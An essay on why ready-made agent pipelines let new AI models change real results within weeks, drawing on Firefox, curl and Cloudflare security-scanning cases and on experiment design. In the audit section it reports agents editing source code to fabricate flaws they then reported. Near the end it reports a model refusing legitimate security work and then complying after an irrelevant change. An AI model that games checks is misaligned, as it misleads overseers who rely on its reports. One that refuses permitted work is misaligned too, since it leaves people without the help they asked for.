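# How Ready-Made Deployment Pipelines Make the Effects of New AI Models Sudden

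## Models, harnesses, pipelines and the delay between release and effect

AI companies release new models several times a year. An organisation that has never used one may need months to benefit from it, but some organisations already run software that gives work to a model, lets it use tools, tests its output and passes the results to the people who decide on them. They can replace the old model with a stronger one without changing the rest of the software, so a release can have an effect within weeks. The frequency and size of these rapid effects matter to developers deciding who should get a model first and to anyone forecasting what the next model will change.

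### From a model to a finished fix

A model is the trained AI system itself. A language model takes in text and returns text. To open a file, run a program or keep a record of earlier work, it needs other software, which engineers call a harness (or a scaffold). They call the model and harness together an agent. Viv Trivedy, who coined the term "harness engineering", counts everything in an agent except the model as part of the harness (Osmani, 2026, *Agent Harness Engineering*).

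*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides the harness into six parts: a context manager, an action interface, an observation interface, a control loop, a verification layer and a store for the state of the work. To see what these parts do, suppose a program crashes whenever someone gives it an empty file, and an agent has to find the bug, write a test that proves it and propose a fix.

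The context manager assembles the model's first input from the instruction, the crash report, a list of available tools and perhaps the team's coding rules. The model responds with a text request to search the code for the function that opens files. The action interface turns that text into a command and runs it. The observation interface then turns the output into something the model can use, cutting a very long log down to the relevant lines. The control loop sends this back to the model to generate the next step, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends the run.

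After a few rounds, the model finds a line of code that assumes every file has at least one entry. It writes a test that feeds the program an empty file and checks that it returns an error message instead of crashing. The test fails when the harness runs it, which proves that the bug is real. The model then rewrites the line. The verification layer runs the new test again, along with all the old ones, and blocks changes to any files the agent isn't permitted to edit. The store keeps the test, the change and a log of each step.

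Someone first has to choose which program and which bug to work on, out of hundreds. The model and harness then produce a proposed fix, which does not improve anyone's software until someone reads it, approves it and ships it to users. The pipeline is the harness plus this surrounding process. Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of model and harness. Swapping the model replaces M and leaves H and the organisation's process unchanged.

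### Five delays

A model release has a real-world effect when it changes finished, accepted results, such as the number of bugs fixed in the shipped product, not just the number of fixes proposed. Five delays separate the release from that effect.

The first step in deploying a new model is getting access to it, which is mostly up to the developer. KQED reported that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that raised fears of powerful cyberattacks, to about 40 technology companies so that they could find and fix their own security flaws. Companies outside that group could not have gotten access sooner by preparing better.

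To connect the model, the organisation then needs an account, a way to give the model access to its code, a way to run tests and a sandbox, which is an isolated machine where generated code can do little harm. A newcomer has to set all of this up, while an organisation with a working pipeline may only need to change the model's name in a settings file. Ready-made toolkits narrow the difference because they now supply the loop, the tools and the sandbox for customers to configure, as Osmani points out.

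Re-tuning the prompts and tools is harder to judge. Osmani advises engineers to add a rule each time an agent makes a mistake, so a mature harness is full of corrections for the habits of particular models. These corrections can become obsolete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, the amount of text it can handle at once. Opus 4.6 mostly did not, so a whole class of Osmani's safeguards became dead code. *Build or Adopt?*, a 2026 study of automated screen testing at Volvo, describes the same work. A new model may break up a task differently or declare it finished sooner, so the team has to revise a custom-built harness with every generation it adopts. With a general-purpose harness, the vendor does much of this work, though Volvo still maintains its own tools and instructions.

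Experiments disagree about how much a harness tuned for one model helps another. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and ran six other models in it unchanged. All six scored 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points higher than in their base setting on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *VERSE* (2026) evolved ten harnesses with a small model, ran them with a different model on software tasks, and found an average benefit close to zero. Fixes for errors that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in commands, seemed to carry over, but fixes for one model's quirks did not. Results varied most on the security tasks in *Reinforcement Building* (2026), where a harness built for one model cut a second model's success rate by 12.2 points and raised a third's by 24.5. The third model gained 32.2 points from a harness built for it.

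These results are less discouraging about the effect of a release than they look, because they compare a new model in an inherited harness with the same model in a basic one. If the inherited harness gives no benefit, the organisation loses the value of its old tuning but still gets whatever the stronger model can do without it. It gets less than that only if the inherited harness does worse than the basic one, as with the 12.2-point loss. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that a model that does well in one harness can do much worse in another, often because the harness doesn't return errors in a form the model can use. But in *Reinforcement Building*, fitting a harness to a new model took only a few hundred training episodes, which suggests that an organisation with good automatic tests can keep this delay short.

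Learning to trust a new model's results takes time because tests run in advance miss problems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on someone having already spotted the sepsis. A pipeline shortens the time needed to build trust because the organisation already has tests, a log of past errors and people who know how to read an agent's work, but some delay remains because the track record is for the old model.

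The fifth delay is the limited capacity of the people downstream. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that agents speed up only the executing. They cite *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found that agents raised the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30 percent. The two figures are consistent if writing code makes up about a quarter of the work behind a release. Doing that quarter eight times as fast would raise output by 28 percent, because 1 / (0.75 + 0.25/8) ≈ 1.28, and even instant code would raise it by only 33 percent. The quarter is only illustrative, because lines of code are a crude measure of speed, but it is within the range of earlier studies, which found that developers spend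 9 to 61 percent of their time coding.

This invented example gives numbers for all five delays. Two companies each have reviewers who can check 40 proposed fixes a week. The first company has no pipeline, while the second has run one for a year. The second company's old model produces 15 sound fixes a week, and the new model could produce 60.

| | No pipeline | Existing pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 7 days | 7 days |
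| Connecting the model | 56 days | 1 day |
| Re-tuning prompts and tools | 28 days | 7 days |
| Learning to trust the results | 56 days | 14 days |
| *Routine use begins* | *day 147* | *day 29* |
| Finding and training more reviewers | 84 days | 84 days |
| *Full effect* | *day 231* | *day 113* |

On day 29, the second company's accepted fixes rise from 15 a week to 40. They stay at 40 until the company has more reviewers, and reach 60 on day 113. The company's integration delay, the time from access to routine use, is 22 days, compared with 140 for the newcomer. The pipeline removed nearly all of the time spent connecting the model and three quarters of the time spent re-tuning and learning to trust it. It did not speed up access or add review capacity, so review became the bottleneck, the stage that limits overall output. If the reviewers had been fully occupied before the swap, accepted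 fixes would not have risen on day 29.

### Why technologies usually spread slowly

Historians of technology would find even the newcomer's 231 days quick. Their standard example of slow adoption is the electric motor. American factories first drove machinery with electricity in about 1883, but by 1900 motors supplied less than 5 percent of their mechanical power, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* The economic historian Paul David, whose account *AI as Normal Technology* follows, found that almost four decades passed between the opening of Edison's first central power station and any clear gain in the productivity figures.

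The reason was that factories were built around steam power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines below. The first owners to buy electric motors kept the shafts, belts and layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Devine writes that owners were "modifying only the front end of the system". The shafts still lost power to friction, and every shaft in the plant still had to turn, however few machines were running.

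Engineers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later gave each machine its own motor. Once the shafts no longer determined the floor plan, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new training and much trial and error. Devine's figures for American manufacturing imply that output per hour of labour rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 percent in the following decade. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call the acceleration a discontinuity and attribute it to the new kind of factory built around the electric dynamo.

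*AI as Normal Technology* applies this history to AI by separating four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or a firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk illustrate the sequence with a language model, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with it, and extremely customized software. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and instant availability removes only one of these limits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The essay concludes that sudden economic effects are implausible and that transformation will take decades.

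*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) concedes that developers now deploy new capabilities instantly, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. It still expects slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so a strong new model does not count against its view. The abstract of a talk that Narayanan gave at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) still gives a timescale of decades. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote Narayanan gave two months later (2026), says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems automating AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) puts measuring progress towards that kind of automation at the top of its research agenda, and repeats the thesis that the speed of human and organisational change sets the pace.

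### What the next model inherits

Even if all of this is true, some releases could still have quick effects. The slow part of electrification was rebuilding the factory, and owners did not have to rebuild for each better motor. The opposing argument is that an organisation that has already developed its harness, tests, permissions and review habits can reuse them with the next model. The remaining delay would then be weeks, and the size of the effect would depend on how much better the model is at that organisation's work, up to the capacity of the slowest stage. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a possible example, in which Mozilla used Claude Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that have since been fixed.

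Stated this way, the claim concerns particular organisations over weeks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor write about whole economies over decades, so both could be right. The two views differ on which work an organisation does once and which it must repeat. An organisation builds a sandbox once, but someone has to read every proposed fix, and reading one model's fixes doesn't reduce the reading needed for the next model's. If most of the effort behind finished work recurs in this way, as the sandwich picture implies, a ready pipeline speeds up the arrival of a fairly small gain.

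The Taftville mill also shows how an old system can limit the benefit of a new component. It is the closest parallel in the history of electrification to a model swap, with a new component at the front of an otherwise unchanged system, and the main inefficiencies remained because that system was suited to steam. A pipeline built around a weak model may have the same fault, for instance if it splits every job into tiny steps that a stronger model no longer needs. Inheriting a pipeline helps most when that pipeline could already make use of a better model.

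Some practitioners report abrupt change. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote that programming had changed "not gradually and over time" but specifically in December 2025, when coding agents began to work. His account is good evidence of how one expert's working day changed, but weaker evidence about finished software, for which the 30 percent rise in releases is more relevant.

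An effect is sudden here if finished results change within weeks of a release by much more than they would have on the earlier trend. If the second company's weekly total of accepted fixes had been growing by one a month, the step from 15 to 40 on day 29 equals about two years of ordinary growth. This definition describes the pipeline's output, which is a separate question from whether the model's own ability jumped or whether AI progress is continuous.

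ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, show how long the delay between release and effect can be. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that chose the model automatically, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in some statements described the release as an advance in usability rather than a leap in capability.

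## Judging whether an organisation can use a new model at once

In the invented example, the company with a pipeline took 22 days to put the new model into routine use, and the newcomer took 140. An organisation that can use a new model at once already has an interface that lets it swap models, an automatic check of results, permission and budget, a queue of suitable work, and enough people to handle the output. An auditor should ask for records of each, because most teams that use an agent will say they are ready.

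### The audit

The model interface is the part of the harness that sends text to the model and receives its replies. It is replaceable if the same job runs on a different model after a change of settings. The best evidence is a recent log of two models doing the same jobs and how long the switch took. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, switches models routinely. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a security pipeline that searches for flaws with whichever model is best at the time and checks them with a different one.

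Without such an interface, instructions written for one model are scattered through the code, and changing models means rewriting much of it. A less obvious sign that an organisation isn't ready is a pipeline that seems to work after the change but returns almost nothing. Cloudflare found that a supplier's temporary error can arrive as ordinary text, so the harness records a failed run as a successful one that found nothing. Its harness now repeats any search that ends without findings.

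An automatic check tests whether a result is real without needing a person or relying on the assessment of the model that produced it. For a reported flaw, the check may be a small test that makes the software fail in the way the report describes. For a fix, it is a before-and-after test like the one in the empty-file example. To judge how reliable the check is, an organisation can ask what share of passing results people later rejected.

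Where the check on a model's reports is weak, engineers have to try to reproduce them by hand, and a model that produces more reports gives them more work. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* gives a false positive rate of about 30 percent at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was testing Claude Mythos Preview and two other models. The rate fell as the company trained the models on the systems they were searching. The article also quotes the networking company Cisco, which wrote that frontier models make wrong claims "at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

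A check also has to be reliable even if the agent tampers with what is being tested. Cloudflare reports that its agents sometimes edited the source code to make a demonstration of a flaw work, then reported the flaw they had created. It now runs every demonstration against an untouched copy of the code. An auditor should look at a few results that the check rejected, since a check that has never rejected anything probably isn't catching false results.

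As well as a contract with the model's developer, the organisation needs permission for the model to read its code, for the agent to run programs on particular machines, and for the team to spend the money. Good evidence is an approval that predates the release and covers a class of models instead of one version, together with unspent money in the budget. The work can be expensive. Cloudflare runs 50 to 200 workers at once, its longest scan took just over 14 hours, and it caps the number of tasks for each code repository.

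An organisation without permission to use a new model has to wait. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program built into phones, cars and televisions. Anthropic offered open-source projects like his access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how he signed the contract and then heard of delays for weeks, until somebody who already had access offered to scan curl for him.

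A queue of suitable work is a list of tasks that are each small enough for one run and have results the check can test. For a bug-finding pipeline, it could be a ranked list of files with a record of which ones the team has searched and which model it used. *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, a Lenny's Newsletter interview with the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, describes using a language model to score and rank files before the team uses compute on the search. When the queue runs out, a stronger model returns duplicates, trivia or nothing. But one poor run doesn't prove that the queue has run out, since a single pass with Cloudflare's first tool caught only about half the bugs that several passes caught.

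The last condition is having enough people to handle the results. An auditor can check this by looking at how many results arrive and leave each week and how old the oldest unreviewed one is. If the backlog is already growing before the new model is swapped in, it will grow faster afterwards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and that some had asked the company to slow down. The count came early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, so it understates what they eventually fixed, but the requests to slow down are strong evidence that those maintainers lacked capacity.

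Programmers are only some of these people. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) reports that support questions rise by an average of 30 percent in the first ten days after a Firefox release. With more frequent releases, the contributors who answer these questions face such increases more often, and there are more help pages to revise and translate.

### How Firefox became ready

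Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tried AI code audits for a few years before they were of much use. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that in Mozilla's early attempts, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and reported vulnerabilities without running anything. Too many of the reports were false for the method to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla had plenty of code to search and engineers to read the results, but no automatic way to check them.

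In early 2026, Anthropic's security researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in Firefox. Anthropic reports that the model identified a memory error in the browser's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. The researchers eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 of these as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Firefox 148, released on 24 February, included most of the fixes.

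Mozilla's engineers had reason to distrust AI bug reports, but Anthropic's came with minimal test cases that let them reproduce each problem quickly. They began landing fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Grinstead compares the effort to an incident response, with several engineering teams pulled in to validate and patch. The work prepared Mozilla for future reports by showing that it could handle a hundred in a few weeks.

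Mozilla then built a harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see which make it crash. Mozilla had done this for years, so it already had much of what an automatic check needs. Through the harness, Mozilla pointed the model at one part of the code, told it there was a bug there, and had it write and run test cases to prove the bug existed.

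The first trials used Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, which are flaws that could let hostile code out of the isolated process in which Firefox runs a website. Engineers watched the runs live and adjusted the prompts and logic. Once this worked well, they ran many copies in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each searching a single file. They also had to connect the search to Mozilla's usual process for security bugs, which includes removing duplicates, judging severity, tracking each bug and shipping the fix. Mozilla thinks other projects may be able to reuse a harness but not this process, which took many rounds of adjustment with the engineers receiving the bugs.

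The pipeline was already running when Mozilla got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers write that once a pipeline is in place, "it's trivial to swap in different models when they become ..." They found that a better model improved several stages at once, because it was better at finding possible bugs, building test cases to prove them and explaining their impact.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced on 21 April that Firefox 150 fixed the 271 vulnerabilities found with the new model, Mythos Preview. Neither of Mozilla's accounts says when it first had access to the model, so the exact time it took to integrate it is unknown. But Mozilla built the harness, swapped the model and fixed the 271 vulnerabilities in roughly the eight weeks after Firefox 148.

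Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes to Firefox a month through 2025. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) gives the average as 21.5. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mozilla breaks down the April total as follows, describing the last three groups only as rough thirds of 111.

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
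|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| *Total* | *423* |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and doesn't usually build an exploit to confirm it. High-rated bugs are serious, but an attacker would normally have to combine several of them to take control of the browser.

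More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and others triaged, tested and managed the releases. Mozilla mentions long days and, in its April announcement, warns other teams that they may have to "reprioritize everything else". Mozilla met the last condition partly by moving people off other work, which many open-source projects are too small to do.

### How much of the jump came from the model

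The rise from the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148 to the 271 found with Mythos Preview followed a change of harness as well as a change of model. Anthropic's comparison of the two figures encourages readers to credit the model alone. In February, Anthropic's researchers ran a two-week search that started with the JavaScript engine. In April, Mozilla ran its own harness on many machines, and engineers who knew the code chose where to look.

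The April breakdown gives a rough idea of how much had changed besides the arrival of Mythos Preview. Excluding the roughly 308 fixes credited to that model leaves about 115, which is more than five times the 2025 average and well above the February and March totals. About a third of those 115 came from other models in the same pipeline. Without Mythos Preview, the total might have been higher than 115, since other models and methods would probably have found some of the same bugs.

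Mozilla doesn't say how many bugs Opus 4.6 found when run in Mozilla's own harness, though it calls the number impressive. flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*, a hostile commentary on a security blog, criticises this omission. The criticism is fair, because Mozilla names two causes, better models and better harnesses, and then attributes the 271 bugs to the model. The blog is less convincing when it argues that the pipeline must be more important because the models are so easy to swap, since a component that is easy to replace can still make a large difference to the result.

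Grinstead gives the model and the harness roughly equal credit. He saw both change, so his estimate is useful, but it is one engineer's opinion and not a measurement. Cloudflare came closer to a controlled comparison by running several frontier models through the same harness. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the models other than Mythos Preview found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use them, whereas Mythos Preview often proved it. Cloudflare published no counts, and it had used Mythos Preview to tailor the harness to that model's own strengths, so the comparison may favour Mythos Preview.

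Some of the jump probably also came from a backlog of old bugs. The bugs Mozilla has made public include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. The first thorough search by any capable system would have found many of these, and a second search with an equally large improvement in the model might find fewer. The Firefox record is good evidence that a prepared organisation can use a new model to finish hundreds of fixes within weeks, but it is a poor basis for attributing 271 fixes, or any other particular number, to the switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

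### Firefox after April

With so many fixes finished, the release schedule began to delay them. Mozilla published a major Firefox release every four weeks, with one scheduled "dot release", a smaller update, in between. On 6 May, Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, told Firefox developers that some finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship, and announced that they would be able to ship fixes every week. Firefox 152 had up to six dot releases. From 1 September, starting with Firefox 155, Mozilla moved to a major release every two weeks.

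Firefox's faster release cycle fits the surge in fixes, but AI may not be the main reason for it. Mozilla says it wants to deliver fixes and finished features sooner and on a more predictable schedule. Google had announced the same two-week cycle for its Chrome browser on 3 March (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*), a month before Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. TechSpot reports that Sylvestre Ledru, a Mozilla director, described Firefox's new schedule as an experiment for now.

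Mozilla also changed its bug bounty rules. The Firefox security team announced on its blog, Attack & Defense, that researchers must supply a simple, reproducible test case to qualify for a bounty, which moves some of the checking from Mozilla's reviewers to the people sending the reports. Mozilla's own automated tools also get seven days to find a bug before an outsider can claim it.

Firefox 159 came out on 27 October with 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Of these, 108 were rated high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low (Security NEXT, 2026, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*). These figures are not directly comparable with earlier counts of advisories, the public notices that describe each vulnerability. Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory bugs under a single CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities,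 as it did for Firefox 152 in June (Mozilla, 2026). It now issues an advisory for every bug (Mozilla, 2026, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*), so the number of advisories would have risen even if the number of bugs had stayed the same.

Counting bugs instead gives a rough comparison. Three grouped entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs after a four-week cycle, or about 158 per fortnight. Firefox 159 fixed 167 after a two-week cycle. The later figure includes outside reports, while the earlier one leaves out bugs with their own entries. Still, the pace in late October seems to have been close to April's, which would be surprising if the April jump were only a backlog.

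Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was still using frontier models to find and fix security bugs. They warn against judging security by CVE counts at all, because vendors don't have to publish an entry for a flaw they find themselves.

### Why Mythos Preview found so little in curl

Stenberg eventually received the Mythos Preview scan on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of curl's code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", but allowed that it might do better on other code.

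Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools' findings in curl had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg points out that the first tools had easier bugs to find. A new model has a smaller effect where good earlier tools have already worked through the backlog, however well the rest of the pipeline runs.

Curl is also far smaller than Firefox, which has tens of millions of lines of code. If Firefox has 20 million, 271 vulnerabilities is one for every 74,000 lines, and the same rate would give two or three in curl. The comparison is rough because Mozilla had not searched all of Firefox, but it makes one confirmed flaw in curl look less like a failure of the model.

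The May scan did not show that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities either, since curl's own totals imply that the project published nearly 50 more between mid-May and mid-October. The 14 October release alone fixed 22, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. He rated one of them high, a level that only two curl flaws had reached since 2021. By then, every report the project received came from researchers using AI.

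The key maintainers were all overloaded by this point. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. On 26 October they began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that more people would help.

The curl team had meanwhile signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which emailed them 45 supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Another three were not bugs at all, and the last recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Most of the reports identified real problems in the code, but somebody still had to decide how much each one mattered. Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote. A stronger model would find more bugs in curl, but the project would struggle to fix them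 any faster.

### Cloudflare's interchangeable models

Cloudflare built its pipeline expecting to keep changing models. It began with about 450 lines of instructions for auditing a single code repository, and took about six weeks to extend this to a system that covered 128 repositories. Each agent gets one narrow job, and the system stores its progress in a database instead of in a model's context, so a crash loses only the current task.

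At Cloudflare, one model searches for flaws and writes a test and a proposed patch for each. Ordinary code confirms that the files the model cites exist, and a separate agent, which cannot file findings of its own, tries to disprove each claim. Claims it cannot disprove go to a second system that runs on a different model. This system removes duplicates, judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the company's live services, and tests the patch. A person must review every patch before it is applied. Cloudflare uses two models because each finds a different share of the bugs, and a second model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

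The search produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 survived the first validation. Findings from another harness brought the pool to 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 duplicates and another 1,154 findings that belonged elsewhere or posed little risk, leaving 7,245 for engineers. Over time, the share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40 to 11 percent. Cloudflare attributes this to giving the searching agents better background on each repository, though someone who saw only the rejection rate might have credited a new model.

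Separating searching from judging also makes a swap easier to assess. Cloudflare can change the searching model and keep the judging model fixed, so that old and new findings are judged by the same standard. A team that swaps models has to watch for new kinds of failure as well as better results, because the new model can behave differently from the old one. In its earlier tests, Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work and then agreed to the same task after an irrelevant change.

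Cloudflare says its bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to reviewing and landing the fixes. In its worked example, a scan of a standard repository finds 80 distinct bugs, and patches are ready for review about 14 hours after it begins. The ten or so most urgent patches reach the live system in five days, and the others take 15 to 20 days because the company releases them gradually to avoid breaking things. A faster model could shorten the 14 hours, but it would make little difference to the time needed to review and release the patches.

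### Scoring two organisations

Two invented companies show how the audit works. One makes accounting software and the other makes scheduling software for hospitals. Both get access to the same new model on the same day. A condition scores 2 if recent records show it is fully present, 1 if it is partly present and 0 if it is missing.

| Condition | Accounting company | Hospital supplier |
|---|---|---|
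| Model interface | 2: ran two models on the same 50 jobs last month | 2: has changed supplier twice, in a day each time |
| Automatic check | 2: a test reproduces every flaw; reviewers reject 5 percent | 0: engineers reproduce every flaw by hand |
| Permission and budget | 2: approval covers new models; a third of the budget is free | 1: approval names the old model; a new one takes six weeks |
| Queue of work | 2: 600 ranked files still to search | 2: most of the code still to search |
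| People | 1: can review 50 reports a week, now gets 30 | 1: two engineers with 20 hours a week between them |
| *Total* | *9* | *6* |
| *Lowest score* | *1* | *0* |

The lowest score is a better guide than the total, because a strong interface cannot make up for a missing check. Judged by the totals, the hospital supplier would get about two thirds of the accounting company's benefit. The accounting company can start within days and can go from reviewing 30 reports a week to 50 before it needs more people.

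The hospital supplier has to wait six weeks for approval, and even then it gains little. Reproducing a report by hand takes two hours, so its engineers can check only ten a week. The old model sent them 20 reports a week, half of them real, and they confirmed five flaws. The new model sends 100, of which 70 are real, and they confirm seven. The new model finds seven times as many real flaws, but the engineers confirm only 40 percent more, and the pile of unread reports grows by 90 a week instead of 10.

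The company would benefit from using the six weeks to build an automatic check. If the check removed the false reports and cut the reading time for each real one to 15 minutes, the same two engineers could confirm all 70 in 17.5 hours. The company would then have to find people to fix 70 flaws a week.

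## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

The number of vulnerabilities found in Firefox rose about twelvefold, from 22 to 271. Separating the model's contribution from the harness's would also have required running the older Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's harness and Mythos Preview in the February search. The model's share matters to an organisation with a working pipeline because only the model changes on the day of a release. If Mozilla's new harness produced most of the increase, a company that already has such a harness should expect much less than a twelvefold rise from its next model.

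### Three kinds of experiment

The simplest experiment keeps the harness and changes the model. A team might run the old and new models on the same 500 source files, both in the old model's usual harness, and count the real flaws each one finds. This is the closest match to a model swap, and it measures what the new model adds in that harness. The result may not hold in another harness, and it doesn't show how much the harness itself contributes. If engineers have spent a year fitting the harness to the old model, the comparison probably also understates what the new one could do.

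A team can test whether its engineering work improves results by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. Such an experiment uses only one model, so it cannot measure the difference between models or show that models matter less than harnesses, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. A large gap between two harnesses may also mean only that one of them was bad.

A crossed experiment runs every model in every harness. It is the only one of these designs that can detect an interaction, where the value of a new model depends on the harness around it. It also requires many runs, since two models and two harnesses need four sets, and five models and four harnesses need twenty. It covers only existing harnesses, so it cannot show how well a new model would do in a harness that engineers later build for it.

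All of these comparisons mislead if anything else differs between the runs, most obviously spending. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI, a minimal harness, and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, yet it scored higher in PI. A team can give both models the same budget, which suits a buyer, or the same amount of text to read and write, which is closer to a comparison of ability. Matching the settings is not enough, because the "high" reasoning effort that the experiment requested everywhere may not produce the same amount of thinking in every harness.

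The number of attempts also affects the comparison. If a model has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of finding the flaw in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If a team gave the new model five tries and the old one a single try, the new model's success rate would be about four times as high even if the two models were equally good.

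Both models also need the same targets. If the new model starts after engineers have fixed the flaws the old one found, it is searching for what the old one missed. A newer model's training data may also include descriptions of published flaws, which would make old code an easier test for it. Finally, both sets of results have to go through the same check, preferably without anyone knowing which model produced which, because a more lenient check makes a model look more productive.

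### Dividing the credit

Suppose a company tests each of two models with each of two harnesses and keeps everything else equal. The table gives the number of confirmed flaws for each combination.

| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 60 | 3 times as many |
| New model | 40 | 240 | 6 times as many |
| *Effect of the new model* | *2 times as many* | *4 times as many* | *12 times as many with both* |

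The new model improves results by a factor of 2 in the old harness and a factor of 4 in the new one. The new harness may, for example, pass on error messages that the old model couldn't use, or let an agent work for hours when the old model couldn't stay on task for more than ten minutes. This seems to have happened at the security company XBOW, where GPT-5 did better in the company's own harness than OpenAI's tests had suggested.

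The model's share of the credit depends on which change the company imagines making first. If it changes the model first, the count goes from 20 to 40 to 240, and the model gets credit for 20 of the 220 extra flaws, or 9 percent. If it changes the harness first, the count goes from 20 to 60 to 240, and the model gets credit for 180 of the 220, or 82 percent.

Averaging over both orders removes this arbitrary choice. Game theorists call the result a Shapley value. Because the two improvements multiply each other, it makes sense to average on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. The model's share is log 2 / log 12 = 28 percent when it comes first and log 4 / log 12 = 56 percent when it comes second, for an average of 42 percent. The harness's share is the other 58 percent. The same average on the raw counts would give the model 45 percent.

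The 42 percent figure depends on a convention as well as a measurement. If the two changes had worked independently, they would have multiplied the count by 2 × 3 = 6 and produced 120 flaws. The company found 240, so combining the changes added a further factor of 2. The averaging method splits that factor equally between them, and no experiment could show that this split is correct.

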